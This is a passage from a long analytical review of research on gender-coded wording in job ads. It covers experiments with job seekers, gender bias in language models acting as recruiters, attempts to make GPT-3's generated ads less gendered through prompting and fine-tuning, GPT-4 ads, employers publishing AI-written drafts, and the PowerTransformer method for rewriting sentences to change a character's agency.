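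If the effect shrank in proportion, the difference in wording between typical real ads would lower a job's appeal to women by only 0.01 to 0.02 points on the seven-point scale. Gaucher and colleagues argue that job seekers read dozens of ads, so their total exposure is comparable. That may be right, but it assumes that small effects add up across ads, which the experiments did not test. The participants also rated the jobs rather than applying for them.

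### Gender-coded words and real job seekers

The closest test of the same idea on job seekers' behavior is *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (Castilla and Rho, 2023). Castilla and Rho studied a North American recruiting platform and scored each posting's femininity by its gender-coded words. MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*, a summary from Castilla's university, reports that the data covered 296,000 postings and 487,000 job seekers. Those job seekers sent recruiters more than 590,000 inquiries, according to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*.

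When a posting's femininity score was one standard deviation higher, the probability that a woman inquired about the job, compared with a man, was 0.3% higher. Even if we read this generously, as a rise of 0.3 percentage points in women's share of inquiries, it would mean only three more women per 1,000 inquiries.

Employers did not choose their wording at random, so this is a correlation. *Language in job advertisements* points out that ads can both influence and be influenced by who works in a field. If firms use warmer language for jobs that women already want, the true effect of the wording is even smaller than 0.3%. A crude femininity score, however, would make a real effect look weaker than it is. More data wouldn't solve either problem. *Words Matter* (Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique, 2021) linked 160,000 ads on an Indian job portal to more than 6 million applications, but even a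 data set that large can't by itself separate the effect of an ad's words from the effect of the job it describes.

Castilla and Rho therefore also ran an experiment. They offered 2,500 job seekers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the chance to learn about a part-time research assistant job. About 1,500 clicked on the link and saw a feminine, masculine or neutral description, chosen at random. The masculine description included words such as "assertive" and "outspoken", and the feminine one included words such as "supportive" and "sensitive". The wording had no significant effect on whether women applied.

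This experiment is better evidence than ratings from students, but it can't exclude a moderate effect. Each version had about 500 readers. If half of them were women, and half of those women applied, the share of women applying would have had to differ by at least about nine percentage points between two versions for the gap to be significant. The experiment therefore makes a large effect unlikely, but the evidence that the effect is very small comes mostly from the platform data.

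Women still respond to wording when researchers ask which ads they prefer. In an experiment reported in *What Job Would You Apply To?*, 5,679 people in five Latin American countries compared ads for the same job. Some ads replaced masculine-coded skills with neutral descriptions or left the skills out, while others used gender-inclusive grammar or added a diversity statement. Inclusive language raised women's stated interest in applying. But comparing two ads side by side draws attention to their differences, and participants could say they would apply without having to do so.

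### Grammatical gender

Discussions of gendered wording often include experiments in Spanish and German, but these change the grammatical gender of job titles. Spanish ads for engineers traditionally use the masculine "ingeniero", even if the employer would welcome a woman. Replacing it with "ingeniera/o" explicitly includes women without changing any adjectives or duties. English has few gendered job titles, so the results don't apply directly to English ads that use words such as "competitive".

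*Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2023) reports an experiment on a job board for Latin America's technology sector. For about seven months in 2020, the board's staff edited a random half of all new ads to make the language gender-neutral. Across 2,201 ads and 104,680 applications, the edits lowered the share of women among applicants by 0.1 percentage points overall, and the margin of error makes an increase of much more than one point unlikely.

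The result was different where neutral ads were rare. For the quarter of ads with the fewest similar edited ads posted within three days, neutral language raised the share of women by 3.7 percentage points. The average share among unedited ads was 14.6%. Del Carpio and Fujiwara suggest that women treat neutral language as a sign of what the employer is like, and that it no longer distinguishes firms if they all use it.

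A second experiment supports this explanation. In it, 546 women who had trained for technology jobs judged two fictional ads, one neutral and one masculine. They expected the firm with the neutral ad to be more inclusive and to offer a better work-life balance. The neutral wording did not make them more likely to think they met the job's requirements, which matches the 2011 result on skill. The effects were larger for the second ad each woman judged, when she could compare it with the first.

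The 3.7-point increase still needs replication. It comes from one quarter of the ads, and the estimates for the other three quarters were slightly negative. If the increase is real, employers who adopt neutral language early could gain a few applicants, but requiring all employers to use it might achieve nothing, at least in the short run.

A German experiment had similarly mixed results. In *The Gender of Opportunity*, Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026) randomly chose 894 of 1,898 job ads and changed only the job title, for example from "Entwickler" (developer) to "Entwickler:in". Across all the ads, the change had no significant effect on applications from women. It increased them by about 2.4 per ad, or nearly 50%, in business and management, but had no significant effect in marketing and sales or in IT and development.

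Gorny and colleagues propose that a small signal works best where women are unsure what to expect. Women may not believe it in a heavily male field and may not need it in a field with many women. This would explain the pattern, but the pattern could also be due to chance. The increase in business and management was only just significant, and even if the titles had no real effect, at least one of the three categories would reach significance about 14% of the time. The result for men is more reassuring for employers. Men's applications did not fall significantly in any category, although many of the 178 people with hiring experience whom the researchers surveyed had expected the new titles to put men off.

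### Ads that ask for a man

The largest effects come from ads that state which gender the employer wants. Del Carpio and Fujiwara summarize two studies of employers who had to stop doing this. In China, Kuhn and Shen found that removing requests for men from ads on a job board raised the share of women among applicants by 4.95 percentage points, from 5.6%. In Austria, Card and colleagues found that the probability of hiring a woman rose by 5 percentage points, from 3%.

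Unsurprisingly, "men only" deters women more than "ambitious" does, because a woman who reads "men only" knows her application would probably be wasted, while one who reads "ambitious" has to guess. These results show that ads can affect who applies and who gets hired, but they provide little support for replacing "ambitious" with "committed".

### Language models as recruiters

Even if no woman reacts to an ad's wording, it could still affect who applies if software uses the text to decide who hears about the job. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested this in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, using six small language models that anyone can download and run on a home computer.

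The researchers used 20 ads with agentic wording and 20 with communal wording, and checked the wording against the 2011 lists. The models first acted as recruiters and rated from 1 to 10 how well each job suited candidates whose profiles were identical except for gender. The models then played a female or male job seeker and rated that person's interest in the same ads.

| Role of the model | Gender of candidate or job seeker | Agentic ads | Communal ads |
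|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Recruiter | Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |
| Job seeker | Woman | 8.35 | 8.47 |
| Job seeker | Man | 8.46 | 8.22 |

When the models played recruiters, they scored women about 0.8 points lower for the agentic ads. Men's scores fell by 0.26 points, which was not significant. When the models played job seekers, the gap for women almost disappeared.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the recruiter result as a penalty for women in agentic ads, but it could also be described as a preference for women in communal ads. Women scored only 0.13 points below men in the agentic ads but 0.42 points above them in the communal ads, so most of the gender difference came from the communal ads. Without neutral ads for comparison, we can't tell whether agentic wording lowered women's scores or communal wording raised them.

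The ads also differed in the jobs they advertised, with agentic ads for jobs such as regional director and communal ads for jobs such as patient care coordinator. The models may therefore have matched women with care work instead of reacting to adjectives. The gap for women remained at 0.69 points when the researchers hid the job titles, and there was no significant gap when they showed only the titles. That rules out the title as the main cause, but the descriptions of care jobs still mentioned care. The 2011 experiments avoided this problem because both versions of each ad were for the same job.

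Real ads show a similar association between wording and gender. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave models 332,044 ads from an Indian government portal and asked whether to interview Mr. X or Ms. X, who were equally qualified. One model, Llama 3.1, chose the woman more often when the ad mentioned empathy and the man more often when it mentioned aggression or supervision. How often the woman was chosen ranged from 1.4% to 87.3% depending on the model, so an average over several models, like the one in the table, can hide large differences between them.

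None of this is evidence about how people respond to ads, because a model playing a female job seeker only produces a number based on its training. Kitahara and Yamaguchi say their recruiter result confirms the 2011 finding, but that finding was about women's interest in jobs, not recruiters' opinions of women. The job-seeker test is the closer comparison, and its effect was close to zero.

Job sites can use language models to recommend jobs, and a site that relied on one of the models in the recruiter experiment might show women fewer ads with agentic wording. Fewer women would then apply for those jobs, even if the wording bothered none of them. The experiment makes this plausible for small models, but larger ones may not show the same gap.

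### How much wording is likely to matter

The best estimate is that gender-coded words in ordinary ads change the share of women who respond by a few tenths of a percentage point. Suppose an employer rewrote an unusually masculine ad, moving it from two standard deviations below the average femininity score to two above. On the generous reading of Castilla and Rho's estimate, the share of women would rise by about 1.2 points, which is less than one additional woman among 50 applicants.

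The field evidence doesn't rule out a larger effect from ads as heavily gendered as those in the 2011 experiments. A language model could produce such ads more often than human writers do, so it is worth checking its most masculine ads as well as its average ones.

It also makes sense to prioritize wording that comes close to stating a preference. GPT-3's request for a "handsome carpenter" is more worrying in this respect than a request for a competitive one. Counting every listed word equally would miss this difference, and "handsome" isn't on the masculine list.

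## Measuring and reducing gendered wording in GPT-3's job ads

Borchers and colleagues tested two ways to make GPT-3's job ads less gendered. Asking for an unbiased ad made almost no difference. Fine-tuning the model on a small set of real ads lowered the generated ads' bias score by 42% and made them look far more realistic. But masculine words probably make up only a small part of that score, so the drop is weaker evidence than it seems that the wording became less gendered.

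### The jobs and the ads

The researchers wanted jobs that GPT-3 associates with men, with women and with neither. They started with occupations that employ at least 40,000 people in the UK and had at least 1,000 ads on a popular job site. For each occupation, they asked GPT-3 what gender the plumber (or nurse, or writer) is and collected 1,000 one-word answers. They then calculated a bias margin:

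bias margin = (half of the gendered answers − the feminine answers) / half of the gendered answers

If 800 answers named a gender and 200 of those were feminine, the margin would be (400 − 200) / 400 = 0.5. A margin of 1 means every gendered answer was masculine, −1 means every one was feminine, and 0 means an even split. The researchers chose five jobs for each group.

| Group | Jobs | Bias margins |
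|---|---|---|
| Associated with men | plumber, engineer, carpenter, electrician, software developer | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Associated with women | nurse, housekeeper, occupational therapist, secretary, social worker | −1.00 to −0.99 |
| Neutral | artist, tester, administrator, project manager, writer | −0.03 to 0.13 |

In January 2022, the researchers collected 85 real ads for each job, or 1,275 in total. They then gave GPT-3 nine neutral prompts, such as "Write a job ad for a carpenter", and generated 40 ads per prompt for each job. These 5,400 ads were the baseline for the later experiments.

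The prompts named only the job, so GPT-3 had to invent the employer, the duties and the pay or leave them out. Its ads were mostly short, averaging 514 characters, compared with 2,846 for the real ones. An employer who supplied some details would probably get a different kind of ad, so the baseline represents using the model with minimal input.

### A score made from word lists

The researchers first measured how often each ad used six kinds of words:

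- masculine words from the 2011 lists
- feminine words from the same lists
- superlatives, because an earlier study had compared their use in recommendation letters for men and women
- "gender-laden" words, which people associate with a gender
- verbs with a positive label for power or agency in the film researchers' lexicon
- words that people had rated above 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, for valence, arousal or dominance

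They then looked for patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the six measures that varies most from ad to ad. It then finds a second combination that varies as much as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. Measures that tend to rise and fall together get similar weights.

In the real ads, the first combination accounted for only 28% of the variation and the second for only 18%. With six unrelated measures on the same scale, each combination would account for about 17%, so the second captured hardly more than a single measure would.

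Four of the measures pointed in a similar direction, and the researchers treated them as signs of masculine bias. Their final score is the average frequency of these four:

score = (highly rated words + masculine words + gender-laden words + superlatives) / (4 × number of words in the ad)

Suppose an 80-word ad has ten highly rated words, six gender-laden words, three superlatives and one masculine word. Those 20 hits give it a score of 20 / (4 × 80) = 0.0625. GPT-3's baseline ads averaged 0.059.

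Now suppose that the employer adds 180 words about hours, pay, location and how to apply, containing ten more hits. The score falls by more than half, to 30 / (4 × 260), or about 0.029, although every word of the original ad is still there and the number of hits has risen by half.

#### What the score leaves out

The final score omits two of the six measures. The researchers dropped feminine words because their relation to the second combination was hard to interpret. Without them, the score can't measure the balance between masculine and feminine wording. If an ad asks for a "supportive, understanding and loyal" secretary, those words from the feminine list add nothing to its score, and adding more of them can lower the score by making the ad longer. The stated goal was ads that neither encourage nor discourage applications from one gender, but an ad that strongly suggests a woman can still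 get a low score.

The power and agency verbs are also missing, and the paper gives no separate reason. Counting them may not have been very useful anyway, because most verbs in the lexicon have positive labels, so counting the positive ones comes close to counting all verbs. The researchers also didn't identify who performs each action. "You will lead the team" and "We lead the market" would count equally, although only the first gives the new employee any authority. The study doesn't show how much power or agency GPT-3's ads give to the people they address.

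#### What the score mostly counts

A score of 0.059 means about 24 matches per 100 words across the four lists. In the Canadian ads from the 2011 study, about one word in 100 was on the masculine list. If GPT-3 used masculine words at a similar rate, removing all of them would lower the score by about 4%, or at most 17% if they were all on the other three lists too. Most of the score therefore probably comes from the other lists.

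Those lists are less clearly about gender. The researchers included words rated high in valence, arousal and dominance because low ratings may fit a stereotype of women. This is doubtful for valence, which runs from negative to positive. In the stories from Reddit prompts, women scored slightly higher on valence than men, whether people or GPT-3.5 wrote the stories. Promising a happy team and the best prospects in the industry would raise an ad's score, though neither phrase suggests a man.

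The four measures may rise and fall together because they all pick up enthusiastic writing. Job ads vary a lot in how hard they sell the job, and those that sell it hard use plenty of superlatives and emotional words. If so, the score measures promotional tone at least as much as masculinity.

When the researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-3's baseline ads, the four measures did not line up as they had in the real ads. The researchers suggest that real and generated ads may differ in the kind of gender bias they have. This result also weakens the case for the score, because the reason for combining the four measures applies only to real ads, and the experiments used generated ones.

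#### The source of the gender-laden list

The paper describes the gender-laden list as 2,311 words scored from an analysis of 32 properties, and credits it to Sap and colleagues, who made the verb lexicon. Their film study contains no such list. It uses the term "gender ladenness" only when describing another film study, by Ramakrishna and colleagues, which started from 925 words that people had labeled.

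This looks like a mistaken citation, so readers can't check from the paper what the list measures. The researchers counted each listed word once, whatever its rating, and the paper doesn't explain whether words associated with women counted too. If they did, words such as "mother" could have raised a score meant to measure masculine bias. The published code may show whether these words counted, but recalculating the results without the list would be better.

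### Asking for an unbiased ad

The easiest way to reduce bias in the ads is to ask for unbiased ads in the prompt. The researchers wrote nine more prompts that mentioned bias, fairness or diversity, and generated as many ads as before. The score fell by 1.3% overall. This table gives the average score for each prompt.

| What the prompt asked for or mentioned | Score |
|---|---|
| An ad without any gender bias | 0.063 |
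| A fair and equal opportunities employer | 0.062 |
| A gender-neutral ad | 0.062 |
| An unbiased ad ("Compose") | 0.062 |
| An unbiased ad ("Write") | 0.060 |
| Equal appeal to men and women | 0.059 |
| A firm committed to diversity | 0.057 |
| A firm focused on diversity in hiring | 0.054 |
| A firm focused on hiring minority groups | 0.046 |

The paper's text describes the overall average as marginally worse than the baseline, but its main table shows the fall of 1.3%. The text is probably wrong, because the averages for the individual prompts also work out to a fall of 1.3%. Either way, the change is too small to matter. The neutral prompts are different wordings of the same request, yet their averages range from 0.057 to 0.061, so choosing a different neutral wording can change the score more than asking for fairness does.

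The prompt about minority groups alone accounts for the whole fall. The other eight average 0.060, slightly above the neutral prompts. However, the researchers found a small but statistically significant reduction for jobs that GPT-3 associates with men.

Prompts that asked directly for fairness or neutrality did no better than neutral prompts, and most did slightly worse. GPT-3 sometimes repeated the instruction. When asked for a gender-neutral ad for an engineer, it wrote that it was looking for an engineer and added, "This is a gender neutral job ad." Such a sentence doesn't change the rest of the wording, and it could even raise the score if the gender-laden list contains words like "men" and "women".

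In one ad generated with the best-scoring prompt, GPT-3 wrote that the employer was focused on hiring minorities and urged artists of color to apply. The score barely reflects such openly stated preferences, though they have affected applicants much more than gender-coded adjectives have, at least where the preference was for men. The prompt was also about minority groups in general, and GPT-3's answer was about race, so the lower score isn't evidence that GPT-3 took gender into account.

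Prompts might still reduce gendered wording. The experiment tested only nine short requests on one early model. None of the requests explained which words to avoid, and newer models generally follow instructions better.

### Fine-tuning on real ads

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on three sets of real ads. The first had 1,163 ads covering all 15 jobs. The second had the lowest-scoring tenth of ads for each job, 127 in total, and the third had the highest-scoring tenth for each job, 125 in total. Each of the three resulting models generated 40 ads per job.

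| Ads | Change in score from baseline | Rated real by software | Judged real by readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, neutral prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3, fairness and diversity prompts | −1.3% | 3% | 3% |
| Real ads | −15.4% | 99% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on all real ads | −17.1% | 98% | 95% |
| Fine-tuned on low-scoring ads | −41.8% | 98% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on high-scoring ads | +9.0% | 96% | 90% |

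Fine-tuning on all the ads gave GPT-3 about the same score as the real ones, as we would expect if the model learned to imitate them. Fine-tuning on only the low-scoring ads brought its score well below the real average, and this reduction was significant for all three groups of jobs. The low-scoring set had one-ninth as many ads as the full set but more than twice the effect. The researchers conclude that careful selection matters more than the number of ads. Combining fine-tuning with the fairness and diversity prompts made both bias and realism worse.

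#### How much longer ads explain

Fine-tuning also lengthened the ads from an average of 82 words to 260. The longer ads included salaries, specific duties and required experience, often in lists and separate paragraphs. As the worked example showed, details like these can lower the score without removing any gendered words.

If ads from all three fine-tuned models averaged about 260 words, we can estimate the number of listed words per ad from the published figures. Baseline ads averaged about 19. The average was about 36 for the model trained on low-scoring examples, 51 for the model trained on all ads, and 67 for the model trained on high-scoring examples. The first of these models produced the least biased ads by score, but they had nearly twice as many listed words as baseline ads and were three times as long.

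But length can't explain all the differences in score. Real ads were more than five times as long as the baseline ads, but their score was only 15.4% lower, so the extra text contains plenty of listed words too. The high-scoring examples also produced a higher score than the baseline, despite the extra length. Training on low-scoring ads led to a score about 30% lower than training on all of them, which length can't explain if the fine-tuned models wrote ads of similar length.

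Length and ordinary detail plausibly account for most of the first 17%, and selecting the ads accounts for the rest. But the selection may also have favored routine detail. An ad that consists mainly of shift times, an address and a list of certificates will have few emotional words and superlatives, so it is likely to be among the lowest-scoring tenth. GPT-3 may therefore have learned to write drier ads rather than to avoid masculine ones.

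This would be easy to test by asking the original model for a 260-word ad with a salary and a list of duties, or by scoring only the sentences that describe the ideal candidate. Those sentences matter most for the argument that women may feel unwelcome, because neutral details elsewhere in an ad don't offset an opening request for a handsome carpenter.

### How realistic the ads were

An ad with no gendered words is useless if no employer would publish it, so the researchers also measured realism, defined as how hard it was to tell GPT-3's ads from human-written ones. They cut every ad to 500 characters, because the human-written ones were much longer, then trained a simple classifier based on word frequencies to separate the two groups. An ad's realism score was the classifier's estimated probability that it was human-written.

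Three people then judged whether ads were real or machine-written, using samples of about 30 from each set. All three agreed in 86% of cases. By majority vote, they identified 97% of the sampled ads from the fairness and diversity prompts as machine-written, but judged every sampled ad from the low-scoring model to be real. Because the sample was only about 30 ads, readers might still be able to spot up to about one in ten of that model's ads.

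The readers' judgments make the overall improvement convincing, but they don't show that the ads were usable, because a realistic ad can be for the wrong job. One fine-tuned model was asked for a plumber ad and produced one for a hospital nurse in Exeter. A reader who doesn't know the prompt would have no reason to doubt it. The mismatch could also distort the bias results, since the nurse ad would count toward the average for plumbers.

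Other fine-tuned ads failed in stranger ways. One asked for an engineer who was "Willing to work as a Christian without compromising your values". This could put off applicants of other religions far more than a superlative would, but the score doesn't measure it. An ad for writers promised a "bonus" and then repeated the word dozens of times. The paper doesn't report how common such failures were, so we can't tell how many ads an employer would have to discard.

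The original model failed mostly by doing the wrong task. It sometimes described what an artist does or explained what a social worker's ad should contain, instead of writing the ad.

The fine-tuned model may also have copied from its training ads. One ad it generated had a closing date of January 26, 2022, the same month in which the researchers collected the real ads, so the date may have come from one of them. With only 127 training examples, the model could also have memorized longer passages, which would look realistic to both the classifier and the readers. The paper reports no check for copying. If copying was common, the low score would partly reflect the wording of the 127 human-written ads.

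### Choosing and judging ads with the same score

The biggest weakness of the fine-tuning result, as the researchers acknowledge, is that they used the same score to select the training ads and to evaluate the outcome. The result from the high-scoring ads has the same problem. It shows that GPT-3 responded to the selection, but not that the score measured gender bias.

The result is still useful because about 127 examples were enough to change how often GPT-3 used hundreds of words, even though nobody specified which words to change. An employer with a better measure of bias could probably use the same method to improve the model's score on it.

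The researchers could have reported two partly independent measures without extra work, because they had already calculated the frequency of feminine words and of power and agency verbs before dropping both from the score. If feminine words had risen sharply in the low-scoring ads, the method would have replaced one kind of gendered ad with another. If high-agency verbs had become rare, the ads might have become less appealing to everyone.

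*Towards gender-inclusive job postings* (Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues, 2022) compared how four commercial tools rated about 160,000 German job ads for gendered wording. The tools rely on much the same psychological research, but they rated the ads differently. An employer who revises an ad to score well on one tool may therefore still get a poor score on another.

The most convincing check would be to show people ads from the original and fine-tuned models and ask whether they would apply and how well they think they would fit in. Ideally, researchers would also advertise real vacancies using ads from each model and count the applicants. Borchers and colleagues point out that posting fake ads would raise ethical problems.

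### Ads written by GPT-4

GPT-4's ads also look more masculine than real ones by the 2011 word lists. *Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, a student poster by Yanni at the University of Vienna, found this by comparing 836 ads by GPT-4 with 839 human-written ads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. The prompts told GPT-4 to act as a recruiter.

| Ads | Masculine-coded | Feminine-coded | Neutral |
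|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 15.1% | 15.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.5% | 7.9% | 13.6% |

The contrast is striking, but the percentages exaggerate it. The poster doesn't give the rule for labeling ads. The usual rule is to count masculine and feminine words, label the ad by whichever is more common, and call a tie neutral. Under that rule, an ad with five masculine words and four feminine ones gets the same label as an ad with nine masculine words and no feminine ones.

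Under that rule, the share of masculine-coded ads depends heavily on ad length. If a model's ads averaged six masculine and three feminine words, scattered at random, about 80% of the ads would be masculine-coded. If the ads were a tenth as long, with the same mix of words, only about 36% would be masculine-coded, because many would contain no listed words.

The share of human-written ads that were neutral, close to 70%, looks suspiciously high. If these ads used words from each list about as often as the Canadian ads did, they would have to average only about 20 to 25 words for that many to be neutral, and few real ads are that short. Either the collection contained mostly fragments, or the software missed many forms of the listed words.

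Length alone can't make an even mix of masculine and feminine words lean toward one gender, though. Among the ads not labeled neutral, 91% of GPT-4's were masculine-coded, compared with 49% of the human-written ones. GPT-4 therefore used more words from the masculine list than from the feminine one.

It is less clear that those words signal a man. Yanni lists "analytical", "decisions" and "competitor" as frequent masculine terms in GPT-4's ads. The first two may simply describe office work, and a competitor is often just another company. Yanni excluded the heading "Responsibilities", which would have counted as feminine, to avoid distorting the results. In the invented example, counting such a heading once in every ad would lower the masculine-coded share from 80% to 69%. Excluding it was sensible, but the same reasoning applies to some of the masculine words.

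The poster also doesn't report whether the two sets of ads were for the same jobs. If GPT-4 wrote more ads for analysts and managers, some of the difference would come from the jobs. Borchers and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 15 jobs throughout, and found a much smaller gap, with real ads scoring 15.4% below GPT-3's. The two figures aren't on the same scale, but both studies suggest that a model with no special instructions uses more words that researchers associate with men than human writers do.

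### When employers publish AI-written drafts

Gendered wording in generated ads matters more if employers publish the text unedited, as most did in a field experiment on an online marketplace for remote work. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) studied 181,962 employers who started to write their first job post between June 7 and July 20, 2023. The marketplace offered a randomly chosen group of them an AI-written first draft based on a sentence or two from the employer. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*.

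About 75% of the employers who were offered an AI-written draft accepted it. The page told them to review the draft and make it their own, but few changed much. On a scale where 1 means that two texts are identical, their published posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to the AI's text. Posts by employers without access averaged about 0.3 when compared with AI drafts for the same jobs. Many applicants will therefore see whatever habits of wording a model has.

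In the 2024 analysis, offering employers the drafts raised the share who published a post from about 25% to 30% and cut the average writing time from 8.1 to 4.5 minutes. The median post grew from 56 words to 88. Posts received about 5% more applications, but the probability that a post led to a hire fell from 19.2% to 15.7%.

The total number of hires barely changed, possibly because the drafts encouraged employers who weren't serious about hiring, or because they made serious employers' posts less effective. The first explanation would be enough to account for the numbers. If the additional posts had led to no hires and the others had done as well as before, the hiring rate would have fallen to almost exactly 15.7%. The lower rate is therefore only weak evidence that the AI's wording drove away good candidates.

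Direct evidence shows that the posts became more alike. MIT Sloan gives the example of a post asking for an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering, when the employer might otherwise have asked for four years' experience with the programming languages Python and Julia. In a later version of the study, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), Wiles and Horton estimate that the losses per post, mainly from job seekers' wasted time, were six times as large as the time employers saved.

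This vagueness may also be relevant to gender. "Go-getter" describes a stereotypically masculine personality, while "four years of Python" describes a qualification that anyone can check. When a model has little information about a job, personality words are the easiest way to fill the ad. Replacing them with real requirements would be an improvement, but adding requirements around them would not, even though both changes would lower the score in the GPT-3 study.

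The experiment's main outcomes were posts, applications and hires, not applicants' gender, so it can't show whether AI drafts attract fewer women. The same design could answer that question. The two groups received nearly 845,000 applications, and because the marketplace assigned the offers at random, a difference in the share of women would be hard to explain without the drafts. The difference could still come from the kinds of jobs the drafts encouraged employers to post, so researchers would have to compare similar jobs.

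Borchers and colleagues doubted that many employers would have GPT-3 write whole ads, because someone would still have to review each one and adapt it to the company. They thought people were more likely to use the model to rewrite ads they had already written. They were too pessimistic about whole drafts, since new employers readily accepted them a year later. But rewriting makes the effect of wording easier to study, because if the duties, pay and requirements stay the same, any change in the score has to come from how the ad describes them.

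## Rewriting sentences to change agency

A rewriting system takes a finished sentence and changes how it portrays a character, while changing as little else as possible. Ma, Sap and colleagues (2020) built one for agency, described in *PowerTransformer*. Stahl and colleagues point out that it does not control power, despite its name. It usually reached the requested level of agency, but it sometimes changed the facts of the story. In a trial on film scripts, it raised women's agency far above men's.

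PowerTransformer builds on OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. The researchers tested it on sentences from short stories and films, not on GPT-3's output, but it could also edit a model's stories because the method doesn't depend on who or what wrote the original sentence.

### The task

Ma and colleagues call this task controllable debiasing. In their main example, "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" becomes "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor".

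An ordinary paraphrase, such as "Mey fantasized about becoming a doctor", would keep both the meaning and the passivity of the original. Part of the bias lies in what the writer has Mey do, so the new sentence has to change her action. Controllable debiasing therefore allows a change of meaning, but only as much as the new portrayal needs. This puts it between making a request more polite, which should preserve what is requested, and turning a good restaurant review into a bad one, which reverses the reviewer's opinion.

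That makes success hard to define. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025), which compares ways to evaluate rewriting, examines how well a system preserves the content that the requested change doesn't concern. By that standard, a rewrite should keep Mey and her wish to be a doctor but can drop the daydreaming. The standard is harder to apply when a single verb conveys both a character's passivity and a fact necessary to the plot.

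The researchers also had no paired examples to train a model on. Translation software can learn from sentences paired with their translations, but nobody had collected thousands of biased sentences paired with corrected ones.

### Training without corrected examples

Ma and colleagues got around this by hiding verbs and training the model to fill them in. The training has five steps:

1. Look up the sentence's verbs in the film researchers' lexicon and give the sentence the agency level that most of them have. Two high-agency verbs and one low-agency verb make a high-agency sentence.
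2. Mask the verbs that signal this level. "Issa enjoyed football growing up" becomes "Issa ___ football growing up".
3. Add a marker for the target level, which is high, neutral or low. During training, this is the level of the sentence the model should produce.
4. Train the model to restore the original sentence from the masked one and the marker.
5. Train it on paraphrases as well. Here the model receives one sentence of a pair, with its agency verbs masked, and has to produce the other.

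After many such examples, the model associates each marker with the kind of verb that fills the blank. To rewrite a sentence, the researchers mask it in the same way but supply a different marker. Given the high-agency marker, the model can complete "Issa ___ football growing up" as "Issa played football growing up".

Both training tasks use the same formula for the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

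loss = −(1/n) × the sum over all n words of log p(word, given the earlier words, the masked sentence and the target level)

The n words are the words of the correct output. If the model gives "enjoyed" a probability of 0.10 at its correct position, that word adds −log 0.10, or about 2.30, to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.50, the word adds only about 0.69. The total loss is the loss for restoring sentences plus the loss for paraphrasing.

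The researchers trained the model on 10,721 sentences from a collection of short everyday stories and 45,000 pairs of paraphrases from television subtitles. The paraphrases were meant to teach the model to change more than one word, and they also served as imperfect substitutes for the missing examples. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of pairs for every combination of agency levels, so in about two-thirds of the pairs the sentences should mean much the same but differ in agency. However, software matched the pairs automatically, and the language of subtitles differs from that of stories.

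### Boosting the target verbs

The marker only encourages the model to choose a suitable verb. To push harder, Ma and colleagues also raise the scores of suitable verbs while the model generates the sentence:

P(next word) = softmax(l + β × A × w)

Here l is the list of scores, or logits, that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary. A is a table with a row for each word and a column for each agency level, filled in from the verb lexicon. The vector w selects the column for the target level, so the formula adds β, the strength of the boost, to the score of every word with that level and leaves the other scores unchanged. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results.

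Suppose the target for "Darla ___ a soft drink" is high agency, and the only three possible verbs have scores of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2. Only "ordered" has high agency, so only its score rises.

| Verb | Score before boosting | Probability, no boost | Probability, boost of 2 | Probability, boost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wanted | 3.0 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| needed | 2.6 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| ordered | 2.2 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

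Without a boost, e to the power of each of the three scores is 20.1, 13.5 and 9.0, for a total of 42.6. The value for "ordered" is 9.0, or 0.21 of the total. A boost of 2 raises its score to 4.2 and its value to 66.7, or 0.67 of the new total. A boost of 5 raises its value to about 1,339, or 0.98 of the new total.

The researchers used a boost of 5, which multiplies a target word's odds against any other word by about 148. Their sampling method strengthened the boost's effect, because at each step the program drew only from the smallest set of most probable words that together made up at least 40% of the probability. In the example, "wanted" passes 40% by itself without a boost, so the program would always choose it. With a boost of 2, it would always choose "ordered".

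The scores in this example are invented. In the actual experiment, the model wrote "darla ordered a soft drink" even without boosting, so the marker must have been enough.

Boosting also affects every position in the sentence, including those that never had a blank. Asked to give Clint more agency in "Clint paused on the trail", the boosted model wrote "clint walked on the trail heading down". The unboosted model wrote "hiked", which the lexicon scored as neutral. The boost probably added "heading down", a direction the original didn't mention, since the researchers treat "headed" as a high-agency verb in another example.

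### Which parts of the system mattered

The researchers removed parts of the system to see how much each one contributed. They measured how often the output had the target level of agency according to the lexicon. To measure how well the rewrites preserved meaning, they used BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in the original and new sentences.

| Version | Reached target agency | BERTScore |
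|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase training only | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase training and boosting | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Both kinds of training | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Both kinds of training and boosting | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The three levels were requested equally often, so a system that ignored the request would still meet it about a third of the time. The version with only paraphrase training did no better. Boosting added 12 percentage points to either kind of training, and training on masked sentences added 47 points with or without boosting.

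The 47-point gain over the paraphrase-only model is hard to interpret because that model received its sentences without masking and had no training on story sentences. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of learning to restore sentences from the benefit of hiding the original verb. Hiding the verb might account for much of the gain, because a model that receives "wanted" can copy it.

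The researchers also tried suggesting a verb to the model. They chose the verb in the lexicon that had the target agency level and was most similar to the masked one. Accuracy stayed at 0.77, and the sentences became less fluent. The suggested verb often matched a different sense of the original verb and broke the grammar.

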